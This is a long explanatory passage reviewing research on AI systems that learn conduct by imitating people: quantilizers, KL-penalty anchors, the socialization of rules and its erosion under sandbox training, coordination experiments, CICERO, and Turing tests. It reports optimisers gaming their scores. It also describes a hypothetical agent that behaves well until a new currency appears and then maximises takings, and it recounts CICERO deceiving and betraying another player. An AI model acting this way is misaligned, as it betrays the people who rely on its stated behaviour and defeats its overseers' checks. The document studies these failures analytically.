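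The imitator's questions to the demonstrator become rare because each answer makes the models that predicted it more probable, until the most probable models agree. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that if the probability of asking at each step is cubed and the cubes are summed over all time, the expected total is finite. They also bound the probability of any event that would have been unlikely if the demonstrator had acted throughout.

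The real demonstrator must be among the models that the imitator considers, and must stay among the leaders, which is highly probable if the threshold for leading is low enough. Nobody can compute exactly with a set of models wide enough to be sure of containing a real person. And if the manager pockets notes, so will her imitator. (Cohen and Hutter have argued informally that imitation is probably safe even for very capable systems, which is a disputed and much broader claim.)

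### Doing better than people without straying far

Developers usually want a machine to do better than the people it imitates. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a compromise called the quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. The designer starts with a distribution of actions, such as those people take, weighted by how often they take them. The machine ranks the actions by a score and picks at random from the top fraction $q$.

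Suppose the records cover 1,000 days of work by sales staff, and each day is scored by its takings. On the day with the highest takings, a salesman defrauded customers, causing €1,000 of harm that the takings don't reflect.

| How the machine chooses a day to copy | Expected hidden harm |
|---|---|
| At random from all 1,000 | €1 |
| At random from the top 10% ($q$ = 0.1) | €10 |
| At random from the top 1% ($q$ = 0.01) | €100 |
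| Always the best | €1,000 |

Taylor proved that a quantilizer's expected harm is at most $1/q$ times that of the original distribution. Restricting the choice to a fraction $q$ of the distribution makes no action more than $1/q$ times as likely as before, so the bound holds even if the designer doesn't know what the harm is. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same limit on expected harm achieves a better expected score.

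The proof assumes that the hidden effects are never good. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines what happens when some of them are. Suppose that the fraud did €999 of harm, and that on each of the other 999 days the staff did €1 of good that didn't show up in the takings, by being kind to customers. The average hidden effect is then zero, so the original bound, which is 100 times the average, is also zero. But the top ten days include the fraud, so a quantilizer with $q$ = 0.01 does €99 of net hidden harm on average. Carey's extended bound, which allows for hidden good of up to €1, gives the same figure. If hidden good has no limit, quantilizers have no guarantee, and only plain imitation still has one.

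Carey also compared the methods on three simulated tasks in which a machine could earn a high score without doing what the designer wanted. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward, but the score rewarded leaning forward. Optimisers exploited the score in all three tasks, and quantilizers achieved the real aim better than the optimisers did. The strictest quantilizer also clearly beat plain imitation in the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including the only one where Taylor's guarantee applied. These quantilizers learned the top fraction from a limited number of examples, so they only approximated the quantilizer in the theorem.

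Repeated decisions weaken the protection. If a machine makes five decisions in a row with $q$ = 0.1, a particular sequence can become 100,000 times as likely, so a sequence that a person produces once in 100,000 attempts could become certain. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions, assuming that the costs are independent.

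A machine looking for a merely good plan might also build a maximiser to do the work. MIRI argues that a quantilizer will avoid this if such delegation is very unusual in its starting distribution. That protection weakens as people get used to handing decisions to optimising software.

### Staying close to a learned imitator

Developers of chat assistants use a softer anchor, the KL penalty described in the first section. So did Meta's CICERO, a system that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy. If $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $R$ the score and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty, the best policy is

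$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short proof. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total, so each answer's log-probability must differ from its starting value by $R/\beta$ plus a constant.

Under a KL penalty, an answer with zero probability in the starting model stays at zero. But *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that language models rarely give a token zero probability, although whole sequences can be extremely unlikely. Unlike a quantilizer, the KL penalty puts no fixed limit on how much more likely an answer can become. With $\beta$ = 1, a one-in-a-million answer reaches roughly even odds if the reward model overrates it by 14 points.

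*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) concerns reward models with heavy-tailed errors, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not vanishingly rare. Suppose the reward model mistakenly gives a garbled answer 10,000 points, and the starting model produces that answer once in a million attempts. A policy that produces it once in 100 attempts gains about 100 points on average, yet its KL divergence from the starting model is only 0.08 nats (units based on natural logarithms). With heavy-tailed errors, some policies can reach any score this way with very little divergence, while being no more useful than the starting model.

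A better reward model would reduce that problem, but the anchor can fail too. The penalty measures the agent's distance from a model that has learned to predict a person the designers trust, not from the person herself. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove that when this model is a Bayesian predictor, staying close to it doesn't reliably control an advanced agent.

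This is because no record can rule out a change of behaviour in circumstances that have never arisen. Under one hypothesis, the manager carries on as she always has. Under another, she does so until the shop first accepts a new currency, then does whatever maximises takings. Every record so far fits both. A Bayesian predictor of the kind studied in algorithmic information theory halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit in its description. If the second hypothesis takes 40 more bits to describe, its weight is about 2⁻⁴⁰ times that of the first.

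An agent trained to maximise takings can wait for the new currency, or introduce it, and then behave as the second hypothesis describes. If the first hypothesis held nearly all the weight, the total KL penalty is about 40 × ln 2, or 28 nats. The agent incurs this penalty only once, however long it continues, so over 10,000 actions it averages less than 0.003 nats per action. But the real manager might never have done any of these things, in which case the agent's divergence from her is infinite.

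In 2024 Cohen, Bengio and colleagues thought existing systems were too weak to show this failure precisely, but they fine-tuned a language model by reinforcement learning and found evidence that the result is plausibly relevant in practice. Real networks aren't exact Bayesian predictors, so the proof shows how the anchor can fail, but not how often it will.

The proposed remedy is to replace "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". The agent would be penalised for departing from a cautious imitator like the one that asks for help. While the true model is among the leaders, this imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does, so an agent that stays close to the imitator must stay at least as close to the demonstrator. In the currency example, the first hypothesis is a leader and gives the ruthless acts no probability, so the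 penalty for them is infinite. Like the cautious imitator, the remedy requires impractical computations.

### Matching what people reward

The guarantees so far concern a system at the end of its training, but developers often train it again. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, ask how long learned conduct survives. They model a population of copies of one agent. In each generation, every copy chooses between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. The environment then rewards one of the two choices, the same one for all copies. Only the copies that made the rewarded choice reproduce.

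Suppose the environment rewards the task in 80% of generations and the rule in 20%, and each successful copy produces two new ones. A typical run of five generations has four that reward the task and one that rewards the rule:

| Share of copies choosing the task | Size after five such generations (start = 1) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 95% | 1.30 |
| 80% | 2.62 |
| 50% | 1.00 |

A single copy does best by always choosing the task, which succeeds 80% of the time. If it chooses the task 80% of the time and the rule 20% of the time, it succeeds only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). But if all the copies always choose the task, the whole population dies the first time the environment rewards the rule.

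If the environment rewards the task with frequency $p$, a share $f$ of copies choose it, and each success produces $m$ copies, the population's long-run growth rate is

$$\log m + p \log f + (1-p)\log(1-f)$$

Apart from the constant, this is the same expression that a cloned cashier maximises, and it has the same solution, $f = p$. The fastest-growing population therefore matches the environment's reward frequencies. The growth that any other mixture loses is the KL divergence between the environment's frequencies and its own. For a 95/5 mixture in an 80/20 environment, that is

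$$0.8 \ln\frac{0.8}{0.95} + 0.2 \ln\frac{0.2}{0.05} \approx 0.14 \text{ nats a generation}$$

Such a population falls behind the matching one by about half every five generations, as the table shows.

The result changes with its assumptions. If each copy faced its own independent judge, always choosing the task would be best. If all copies received the same judgement half the time, the best share would be 88%. It would be 89% if copies that broke the rule kept a tenth of their offspring.

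Brennan and colleagues then compare ways of setting the mixture when nobody knows the frequencies in advance. One is to give the task and the rule fixed weights. An agent built this way has a price. If it responds at all to the value of the task, a valuable enough task will make it break any rule, and it will share a confidential document once the request is sufficiently urgent. (They don't claim that reinforcement learning from human feedback must have this flaw, because a learned reward can depend on the situation in more flexible ways.)

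An agent can instead count how often people reward the task in each situation. If it has met a situation $n$ times and seen people reward the task $k$ times, it chooses the task with probability $(k+1)/(n+2)$. As $n$ grows, this probability approaches the true frequency of reward, including zero where people never reward the task. Brennan and colleagues call this process socialization when the rewards come from people. In a simulated environment with 144 situations, the counting agent was losing 0.005 nats per generation after 20,000 generations, compared with 0.074 for the best fixed weights.

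### How later training wears conduct away

Now suppose developers move the counting agent to a sandbox, a test environment that rewards only completed tasks. In some situation, people have rewarded the rule on all $h$ occasions. After $n$ sandbox trials of the same situation, the agent breaks the rule with probability

$$\frac{n+1}{h+n+2}$$

This reaches one half when $n = h$, so reversing the habit takes as much sandbox training as the human experience that formed it. Violations start much earlier. After $j$ trials the chance of a violation is roughly $j/h$, and over $n$ trials these chances add up to about $n^2/2h$. A first violation therefore becomes more likely than not after about $\sqrt{2h \ln 2}$ trials.

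| Agent's memory | Human experience | Sandbox trials until the habit reverses | Sandbox trials until a violation is likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts everything | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Counts everything | 100 | 100 | 12 |
| Counts everything | 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |
| Forgets (moves 10% towards each new result) | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Forgets (moves 10% towards each new result) | Unlimited | 7 | 5 |

A hundred times more human experience delays the reversal by a factor of a hundred, but the first violation by a factor of only about nine. These figures are for a single monitored copy. With $M$ copies running at once, the first violation comes about $\sqrt{M}$ times sooner. After 10,000 human judgements, for example, it would take about 118 trials with one copy and about 12 with a hundred. For an agent that forgets, human experience beyond a certain amount adds almost no further delay.

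Developers could instead build in a prohibition that no later training can change. The prohibition does better when the rule is right. Over 139 encounters with a situation in which people never reward the task, the counting agent breaks the rule 4.5 times on average, mostly while it is still learning, whereas an agent with the prohibition never breaks it. But if people reward the task 5% of the time, a population with the prohibition dies out after 20 encounters on average. A strong initial bias towards the rule, equivalent to 10,000 observations, reduces the expected violations to 0.014 and still allows the agent to learn, though very slowly.

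Brennan and colleagues tested whether networks behave like the counting agent by training small ones, with two hidden layers of 32 units, on the 144 situations. Some learned to predict which choice people would reward, and others learned by reinforcement to repeat their own rewarded choices. In each group, some networks trained only on the newest observation, and others also replayed their whole history.

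After 20,000 generations, the predicting network with full replay lost 0.0011 nats a generation, less than the counting agent. Without replay, it lost 0.13. The reinforcement networks lost more than 1 nat, because in each situation they moved towards always making the choice that was rewarded more often.

All of them then went through 3,000 generations in the sandbox, about 21 trials of each situation. In the situations where people had never rewarded the task, the predicting network with full replay was breaking the rule 12% of the time by the end, close to the counting agent's 13%. Predicting networks without replay were breaking it more than 97% of the time after only 3.5 trials per situation. The reinforcement network with full replay still followed the rule almost every time, while the one without replay stopped following it completely.

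Memory preserves bad habits just as well as good ones. When the sandbox came before the human rewards, the counting agent and the predicting network with full replay still broke the rule about 10% of the time after 20,000 generations with those rewards. The predicting network without replay broke it less than 10% of the time within about 30 generations.

Fine-tuning a language model only on new task data is closer to the case without replay, which would be a reason to expect quick erosion. But these networks had two or three numbers as input and two possible actions, and the results are averages over five runs. The draft states plainly that it doesn't establish whether language models behave this way. It also discloses that ChatGPT and Claude provided derivations of several of the mathematical results, and that the authors reviewed and edited the drafts themselves.

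Brennan and colleagues' model assumes that the rewarded choice is given and accurately observed, so it doesn't cover agents that deceive or manipulate whoever judges them. It also leaves out asking for clarification, which is the sole basis of the cautious imitator's guarantee. It treats the environment's rewards as the target whether or not they are good, so a badly designed environment would socialize an agent as effectively as a well-designed one. Brennan and colleagues propose an experiment on an open-weight language model that would vary the order and length of the two kinds of training, with and without replay, and measure how soon violations appear.

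## Experiments with agents that learn conduct from others

The proofs assume that the machine already knows whom to copy, but an agent placed among others has to work out who knows what to do, which parts of their behaviour matter, and how to fit in with a partner who may act unexpectedly. Researchers have tested these abilities in simulated worlds, in games with people, and in groups of language models.

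### Following a guide and remembering the route

In *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023) built agents that learn a route from a demonstrator with no further training. An agent moves through a simulated landscape containing coloured spheres. It gains a point for each sphere it enters in the right order and loses one for each wrong sphere. Each episode has a new random order, which is hidden from the agent. With five spheres there are 24 possible orders, and two are correct (a single circuit in either direction), so a random guess is right one time in twelve.

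The agents trained on no human data. They learned by reinforcement learning in worlds where a scripted bot that knew the order came and went. Unlike behavioural cloning, this training never rewarded an agent for resembling the demonstrator. Following the bot simply earned more points than guessing. The researchers then took away the ingredients of the training one at a time:

| Ingredient | What it provides | Result without it |
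|---|---|---|
| An expert in the world | Someone who knows the order | No score; the agent learns to avoid the spheres |
| Memory | A trace of what has happened in the episode | No score |
| Attention loss | An extra training task, predicting where the other player is | No score; the agent ignores the expert |
| Expert dropout | The bot disappears and returns at random | The agent recalls the route poorly once alone |
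| Automatic adjustment of difficulty | Worlds become harder as the agent improves | Clearly lower scores in complex worlds |

To measure how much an agent learned from the expert, they compared its scores when the expert was present throughout, present for the first half only, and absent. With $E$ for the expert's own score, the measure is

$$\text{CT} = \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{solo}}}{E} + \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{A_{\text{half}} - A_{\text{solo}}}{E}$$

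Suppose the expert scores 20. An agent that can only follow scores 0 alone, 20 with the expert present throughout, and 10 if the expert leaves halfway, so the measure is 0.75. An agent that also remembers still scores 0 alone but scores 20 in both other cases, so the measure is 1. An agent that doesn't need the expert scores the same in all three cases, so the measure is 0.

In a small, empty world with four spheres, one agent first learned to follow a demonstrator bot, then to remember what the bot had shown it, and finally to do without the bot. By then it was trying different orders of the spheres on its own and completing the circuit more efficiently than the bot. An agent trained without a bot never reached that point. Imitation let the first agent begin to solve a problem it couldn't have started on alone, and reinforcement learning then enabled it to outperform the bot.

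The best agent, trained on the harder worlds, also remembered what it had seen. After 900 steps with an expert, it kept scoring well for several more 900-step periods, although no training episode had lasted more than 1,800 steps. It did so whether the expert was the bot or a recording of a human player. In another test, the expert went round the circuit in one of two directions. Over 1,000 trials, every correct circuit the agent completed went in the direction it had been shown.

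The agent copied the bot just as faithfully when the bot demonstrated a wrong order. It kept to the wrong route after the bot had gone, even though it lost points for wrong spheres. Bhoopchand and colleagues attribute this to the training, in which every expert had been nearly perfect. They expect that a mixture of good and bad experts would teach an agent to be selective, but they didn't test this.

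The results also don't show whether the agent remembers a path across the ground or the order of the spheres, which would be closer to learning the rule. Moving the spheres when the expert leaves would show which it remembers. The only human demonstrator was a member of the research team, so it's unclear how well the agents would learn from people in general.

*What is the simplest model that can account for high-fidelity imitation?* (Leibo, Köster and colleagues, 2022), a commentary that cites an earlier version of this work, argues that imitation needs very little built-in machinery. It proposes that trial and error in the right environment can produce both copying to get a result and copying of rituals. Results from the agents in the simulated landscape support the first claim, although the agents needed extra help to pay attention to others. The claim about rituals needs other evidence,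 because the agents' world had no customs for them to copy.

### Why strong players can be poor partners

An agent can follow a guide without the guide's cooperation. But when two players depend on each other, an agent that is excellent at the game can still fail because it misjudges its partner.

Agents had reached expert level in Go and several video games largely through self-play, in which an agent trains against copies of itself. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) explains why this works less well in cooperative games, where a partner's mistakes also lower the agent's score. In one competitive example, an agent expects 3 points because it assumes the opponent will make the best reply, but the human opponent blunders and the agent gets 7. In the cooperative example, the agent chooses a branch worth 8 points if its partner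 also plays perfectly, but the partner makes a mistake and they get 1.

Agents that train together can also develop private codes. In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. One group of agents came to use the hints "red" and "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, a code no person would understand straight away.

Carroll and colleagues tested the problem in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, and serve it for 20 points, in kitchens that make them get in each other's way or depend on each other. The researchers recorded about 16 games between people for each of five kitchens, and split the recordings in two. They trained one clone on each half. The first clone was available during training, and the second stood in for a person in the tests. They compared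 three kinds of agent:

- agents that had trained with copies of themselves or with a population of similar agents;
- the first clone itself;
- an agent that learned by reinforcement learning with the first clone as its partner.

The self-trained agents did very well with each other but struggled to match the clone when paired with the stand-in. The agent that had practised with a clone did better than the self-trained agents and generally better than the clone itself, so a rough copy of a person was more useful as a training partner than as a player. The clones sometimes got stuck repeating an action, such as walking into the other cook, so the researchers added a rule that made a stuck clone move at random.

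In a further test, a planning program used the first clone to predict its partner's exact actions. This worked well when the model of the partner was accurate, but the planner could do much worse with the imperfect clone because the two cooks got stuck. The clone's errors affected the reinforcement learner less, because it had learned habits that worked with a partner of roughly that kind and didn't depend on a single prediction.

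With real people, the agent that had practised with a clone again did better than the self-trained agents in most kitchens, and significantly better in some. Its advantage was smaller than with the stand-in, which isn't surprising, since the clones predicted real players much worse than they predicted each other. After watching the games, Carroll and colleagues concluded that the agent did better because it adapted to what the person was doing.

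Training with more varied partners is another way to prepare an agent for people. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people played with four agents in one of the *Overcooked* kitchens. Only the agent trained to handle a diverse set of conventions beat the average score of 3.25 for play with an expert human partner, and the evidence for that is weak (p = 0.045, where 0.05 is the usual limit). Of 5,000 situations this agent met in play with people, 2,349 matched one particular convention with a probability above one half, so people often seem to play in ways that no single convention describes.

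Training partners that use different strategies may still all have the same preferences. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a cook who dislikes onions and fetches only tomatoes. An agent that had practised with many partners that all aimed for the highest score added onions to the pot anyway, which produced worthless mixed soups. The proposed remedy is to include training partners with preferences that lower their scores. Partners trained to imitate recordings of real players could also have such preferences, but only if the recorded players had them.

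### Planning without straying far from people

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory, but hardly anyone wins without allies. They negotiate in private and then all move at once. In 2022 a team at Meta presented CICERO, which plays the game with people and negotiates in ordinary English.

The team trained one model on records of online games to predict the moves people make. Imitation alone produced a weak and gullible player. In human games, a message thanking someone for agreeing to withdraw from Paris usually follows a real agreement. A model trained only to imitate these games may therefore withdraw from Paris when it receives such a message, even when there was no agreement and the move is a blunder.

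CICERO instead used the imitation model as an anchor. It searched for moves with a high expected value, minus a penalty for departing from what the model predicted a person would do, and it forecast the other players' moves by assuming they chose in the same way. In 40 games in an anonymous online league, it scored more than twice the average of the human players and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game. Only the complete system played in the league, so this result doesn't show how much the anchor contributed. *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* (Trivedi, Sharma and Parkes, 2026) reports that search tied to a model of human behaviour also wins often with human partners in Hanabi.

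CICERO's designers described it as largely honest and helpful to the players it talked to. It wrote its messages to fit the moves it was planning at the time. Peter Park, Simon Goldstein and colleagues disputed this description in a 2024 survey of AI deception, using records of CICERO's games. In one game CICERO, playing France, arranged with Germany to move into the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone moved there, and reported back to Germany once England believed the promise.

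A message can match the sender's next move and still be part of a plan to betray someone later, so the designers' method was a weaker safeguard than their description suggests. The source of the deceit is less clear. People lie in Diplomacy, and a system trained on their games will have learned the patterns of those lies, but planning could also produce a betrayal because it improves the system's position. The game records alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

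### Supplying the reasons that recordings leave out

A recording shows that a player's cook walked left, but not that the player meant to clear the way. Two groups recently tried to supply the missing explanation, one by inventing the player's thoughts and the other by stating the norms that players seem to follow.

Trivedi and colleagues build on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people guide their actions by talking silently to themselves. Nobody recorded the players' thoughts, so a model that handles both images and text makes them up. Given eight clips at a time, it describes, in the player's voice, what distinguishes the behaviour in each. A second network learns to produce a numerical code for such a description from the most recent play. A third learns to choose actions from the situation and the code. During a game, the agent updates its "inner speech" at regular intervals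 and acts on it in between.

They compared this agent with a plain clone that used the same kind of network to choose actions. Each played 100 games of *Overcooked* with a model of a human player:

| Kitchen | Plain clone | With inner speech |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped room | 115.8 | 151.8 |
| Cramped room, seen as images | 73.6 | 108.8 |
| Asymmetric advantages | 215.8 | 227.6 |

The gain in the cramped room is almost two more soups a game, but it is less clear that the words caused it. In a separate task, where a robot arm lines up a box, the researchers replaced the speech with random numbers. The agent did worse than with real descriptions but still better than the plain clone, so some of the improvement there came from something other than the content of the speech. A designer can also type in a description, such as gripping the box from the right, and the agent will often follow it, which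 makes the imitation easier to steer. But the thoughts are a language model's guesses about behaviour, and the *Overcooked* partner was itself a model, so the results don't yet show that people would find the agent easier to work with.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination*, did test their agents with people. In their game, one player controls a pedestrian and the other a vehicle, and their paths cross. Both start with 50 points and lose some whenever they speed up or slow down. Whoever crosses first gains another 50. In a collision both lose everything and pay a penalty on top, of 100 points for the vehicle and 150 for the pedestrian. A typical round lasts about six seconds. The researchers recorded 3,456 rounds between people, with 96 participants, and compared those that went well with those that went badly.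 Three features distinguished them:

- Outcome predictability: it becomes clear early who will go first. The researchers measure this by entropy, the uncertainty of a forecast in bits. If the chances of pedestrian first, vehicle first and collision are 90%, 8% and 2%, the entropy is about 0.54 bits. If all three are equally likely, it is 1.58.
- Value alignment: one player claims priority and the other gives way. An angle describes how much weight each player gives to the other's result, from 0° for pure self-interest to 90° for pure altruism. In good rounds the two angles add up to about 90°.
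- Advantage awareness: the player who is better placed to go first usually does.

The researchers then put language models into moments from the recorded games and asked them to choose a speed for the next two seconds. A network trained on the human games estimated the risk of collision. With no guidance, three of the five models raised the risk without becoming more likely to cross first. A fourth raised both the risk and its chance of crossing first, and the fifth was safer than people but gave way too often. When the prompt included the three principles, the models were generally better at balancing safety against crossing first.

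Language models are too slow to play such a game live, so for the test with people, the researchers trained small, fast policies to reproduce the decisions of one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, under different prompts. When a person played with the policy based on the principles, the two players' combined score was nearly four times as high as with the unguided policy, and 43% higher than when people played each other. The human partners also scored more with this policy than with any other.

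However, a policy with a much simpler instruction, to put avoiding collisions ahead of going first, did almost as well. The policy with the principles scored only 12% more, which implies that the simpler one also beat the human games, by about 28%. Much of the improvement over human play therefore didn't need all three principles. They matter more when two copies of one policy meet, because identical agents that ignore who is better placed have no way to decide which should yield.

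Yang and colleagues also trained four imitators on the recorded rounds, one on only the best rounds and the others on progressively wider selections. In games among the programs, none matched the policy with explicit principles. The imitator trained on only the best rounds did worst, and Yang and colleagues suspect that it never learned to recover when coordination started to fail, a weakness that DAgger's corrections address.

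The researchers conclude that imitating recorded movements can't recover the logic of human coordination. A test of four small networks doesn't support so broad a conclusion, since more data or corrections during play might help. The principles came from the same recordings, so human behaviour did contain the necessary information, but the researchers had to extract it by sorting the good rounds from the bad and deciding what to measure.

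### Learning a group's rules from its silence

When a newcomer to a group does something wrong, people often ignore her and leave her to guess what it was. Wynn and colleagues created this situation for language models, using rules so arbitrary that they were unlikely to have appeared in the models' training data.

In one experiment, a community of agents debates difficult multiple-choice questions. Two established members, both running GPT-5 Nano, know a rule about how messages must be written. The newcomer, running the small model Gemma 3 4B, doesn't. If its message follows the rule, the others share their reasoning, which helps it answer correctly. Otherwise, each of them replies with a refusal, such as "No response." Over 50 questions, with three rounds of discussion each, the newcomer at first mostly watches the others and later mostly takes part. The researchers used 48 rules, including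 ones that require a tick symbol in every message, the word "true" exactly twice, or the invented word "plok" in place of "therefore".

Memory alone didn't help. When the newcomer had a record of its last ten debates, including its own messages and the replies, its accuracy stayed below 30%, lower than when the others shared their reasoning unconditionally. Even Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model, rarely followed the rules in this condition. But the newcomer's instructions told it only to find constructive ways to restart a discussion if others wouldn't engage. They didn't mention that a hidden rule might be the reason, so the result may reflect a failure to suspect a rule as much as a failure to work one out.

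The researchers next added a "normative module", a separate component that edits the newcomer's message before it goes out. They tried four designs. One rewrites the message to resemble those of the established members, and another first puts the rule into words. A third compares accepted messages with rejected ones, and the last keeps notes on what each member seems to believe. All of them helped to some extent, but success depended heavily on the type of rule:

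| What the rule requires | How often the newcomer complied |
|---|---|
| Inserting a symbol or fixed phrase | 61% |
| Using a word at least a given number of times | 42% |
| Replacing one word with an invented one | 30% |
| Using a word an exact number of times | 17% |

Small differences in a rule's wording could affect compliance more than its logic. With one module running on Qwen3 8B, the newcomer began its messages with "gramblix" 62% of the time when the rule required that word, but complied less than 2% of the time when the required word was "zorbax". An agent that understood the need for a required opening word should have done about equally well with both.

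In the test of over-imitation, individual members were given habits that nobody enforced, such as putting a star in their messages while the rule required a lightning symbol. The modules that followed the rule best also copied the most habits. In one case, the module's written description of the rule correctly included the lightning symbol but also included the star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish".

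Copying everything makes sense in this version of the test because it gets the newcomer in and has almost no downside, like copying every step at an opaque puzzle box. The simplest module was also told to match the patterns in the others' messages, so its copying was partly obedience. The modules that compared messages or tracked beliefs provide stronger evidence, because they were told to find the smallest rule that explained the difference and still copied habits, though apparently somewhat less.

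Wynn and colleagues therefore made the habits take up more of each message. They limited the newcomer's messages to 200 words and told it and the modules about the limit. The habits now included opening with a Shakespearean sonnet or breaking the reasoning into twelve numbered steps. Accuracy and compliance fell steeply for nearly every combination of module and model. With Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model used in the modules, both fell by more than half.

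Wynn and colleagues infer from this drop, which was largest where copying had been most common, that the copying continued. This is reasonable, because an agent that left out the sonnet but kept the required symbol should have lost little. But they give no rate of copying for the burdensome habits, so the experiment doesn't show how often an agent started on a sonnet and how often it failed for some other reason.

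Preschoolers in the 2016 experiment by Keupp and colleagues did cut back on useless steps when those steps had a drawback. The comparison is suggestive, though the two tests differ greatly. A child watches a person handle objects she partly understands, and can often tell from the person's manner which actions are deliberate. The newcomer sees text, and learns of its mistakes only through refusals. Still, the agents had been told the word limit, and a sonnet uses up words. They had enough information to see the drawback, but on the researchers' interpretation they didn't act on it.

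The choice of models also limits the conclusions that can be drawn. The detailed results for the modules come from GPT-5 Nano, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 31B, none of which is among the strongest systems of 2026. Compliance averaged about 35% with the first two and 69% with Gemma 4 31B, so a more capable model can make a large difference. More elaborate reasoning made little difference by comparison. When Qwen3 8B also considered what members believed about one another's beliefs, compliance on six of the rules rose from 20.0% to 21.1%. Wynn and colleagues maintain that the failure isn't merely a matter of scale or prompting. Their results fit that view, but establishing it would require the same tests on much stronger models.

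In the experiments where copying led to good conduct, something besides imitation determined which parts of the behaviour to keep. This was a score for the agents in the sphere and cooking experiments, a planner for CICERO, and a team of researchers for the road-crossing policies. For the newcomer to the debate, the only feedback was the others' silence. It learned the group's symbols and odd words by imitation, but could not tell which of them the group cared about.

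## Measurements of how human-like language models behave

Language models copy from a much wider record of human behaviour than the agents in the last section did. Researchers have measured in several ways how well the models copy people, and the results depend heavily on the measure. A model can pass for a person in a short chat and still be bad at predicting how much money a particular person will share with a stranger.

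### Being taken for a person

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both claiming to be human, and must decide which is the person. Many later tests gave the judge only one partner. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) had participants chat with a single partner for five minutes. Participants judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, real people 67% of the time, and ELIZA, a simple rule-based program from the 1960s, 22% of the time. *Who are you?* (2026) describes a much larger single-partner game, in which over 1.5 million players had two-minute chats. When their partner was a bot, players guessed correctly only 60% of the time.

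Turing's version of the test is harder for the machine than one in which the judge has a single partner, because the judge can compare the machine with a real person instead of a general idea of how people write. In earlier tests of this kind, judges identified older language models more than 90% of the time. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, tested newer models with 126 students at UC San Diego and 158 paid online participants. Each participant was the judge in four rounds and the human witness in four others. Judges wrote to both witnesses on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose the one they thought was human. The researchers analysed 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages.

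Every language model received instructions to convince the judge that it was human, along with background such as recent news. Some prompts also included the persona of a young, rather introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

| Machine | Student judges who picked it as the human | Online judges who picked it as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 45% | 65% |
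| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% |

The persona raised GPT-4.5's overall rate from 36% to 73%. Without it, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group, although it had been told to seem human. This fits the persona selection model, because the prompt has to elicit a character other than the Assistant. People were also partly responsible for the success, since Jones and Bergen chose this persona after trying five prompts on seven models. Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models may be less able to work out for themselves what would make them seem human.

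In a repeat of the test with longer, 15-minute chats, judges still often mistook the language models for humans. They picked Llama with the persona as the human 56% of the time, GPT-5 59% and ELIZA 17%. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn.

Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, which is odd for an imitation. If it had behaved just as the human witnesses did, they would have picked it half the time. They evidently noticed a difference and drew the wrong conclusion from it. Jones and Bergen attribute this to the judges' expectations, since a witness can win by matching a judge's idea of a person or by not matching the judge's idea of an AI. Some judges chose ELIZA because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. People also differ in how human they seem to strangers, so a machine can beat most witnesses while still resembling some of them. GPT-4.5 had also been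 told to play an introverted 19-year-old, and the human witnesses had not.

The conversations covered little that would reveal a person's conduct. Judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were most often right when they typed something strange or told the witness to ignore its instructions, but few tried this. Questions about human experiences were among the least effective, perhaps because the training text contains many descriptions of experiences such as being in love. A judge could learn how a witness talks about honesty, but could not test whether it acts honestly, for example by handing it money.

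### Reproducing particular people

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, used a more exact standard, comparing each simulation with the real person it imitated. They recruited 1,052 adults in the United States, and an AI interviewed each for about two hours about their life and opinions. To simulate a participant, the researchers gave GPT-4o the whole transcript, about 6,500 words on average, and told it to answer as that person would. The participants and their simulations then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes. They also took a personality test, played economic games and took part in five psychology experiments.

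People don't always give the same answer twice, so the participants did everything except the interview again two weeks later. On average they repeated 81.25% of their survey answers, or about 144 of the 177. The simulations matched 68.85% of the participants' original answers, or about 122. Dividing one by the other gives the normalised accuracy:

$$\frac{68.85}{81.25} \approx 0.85$$

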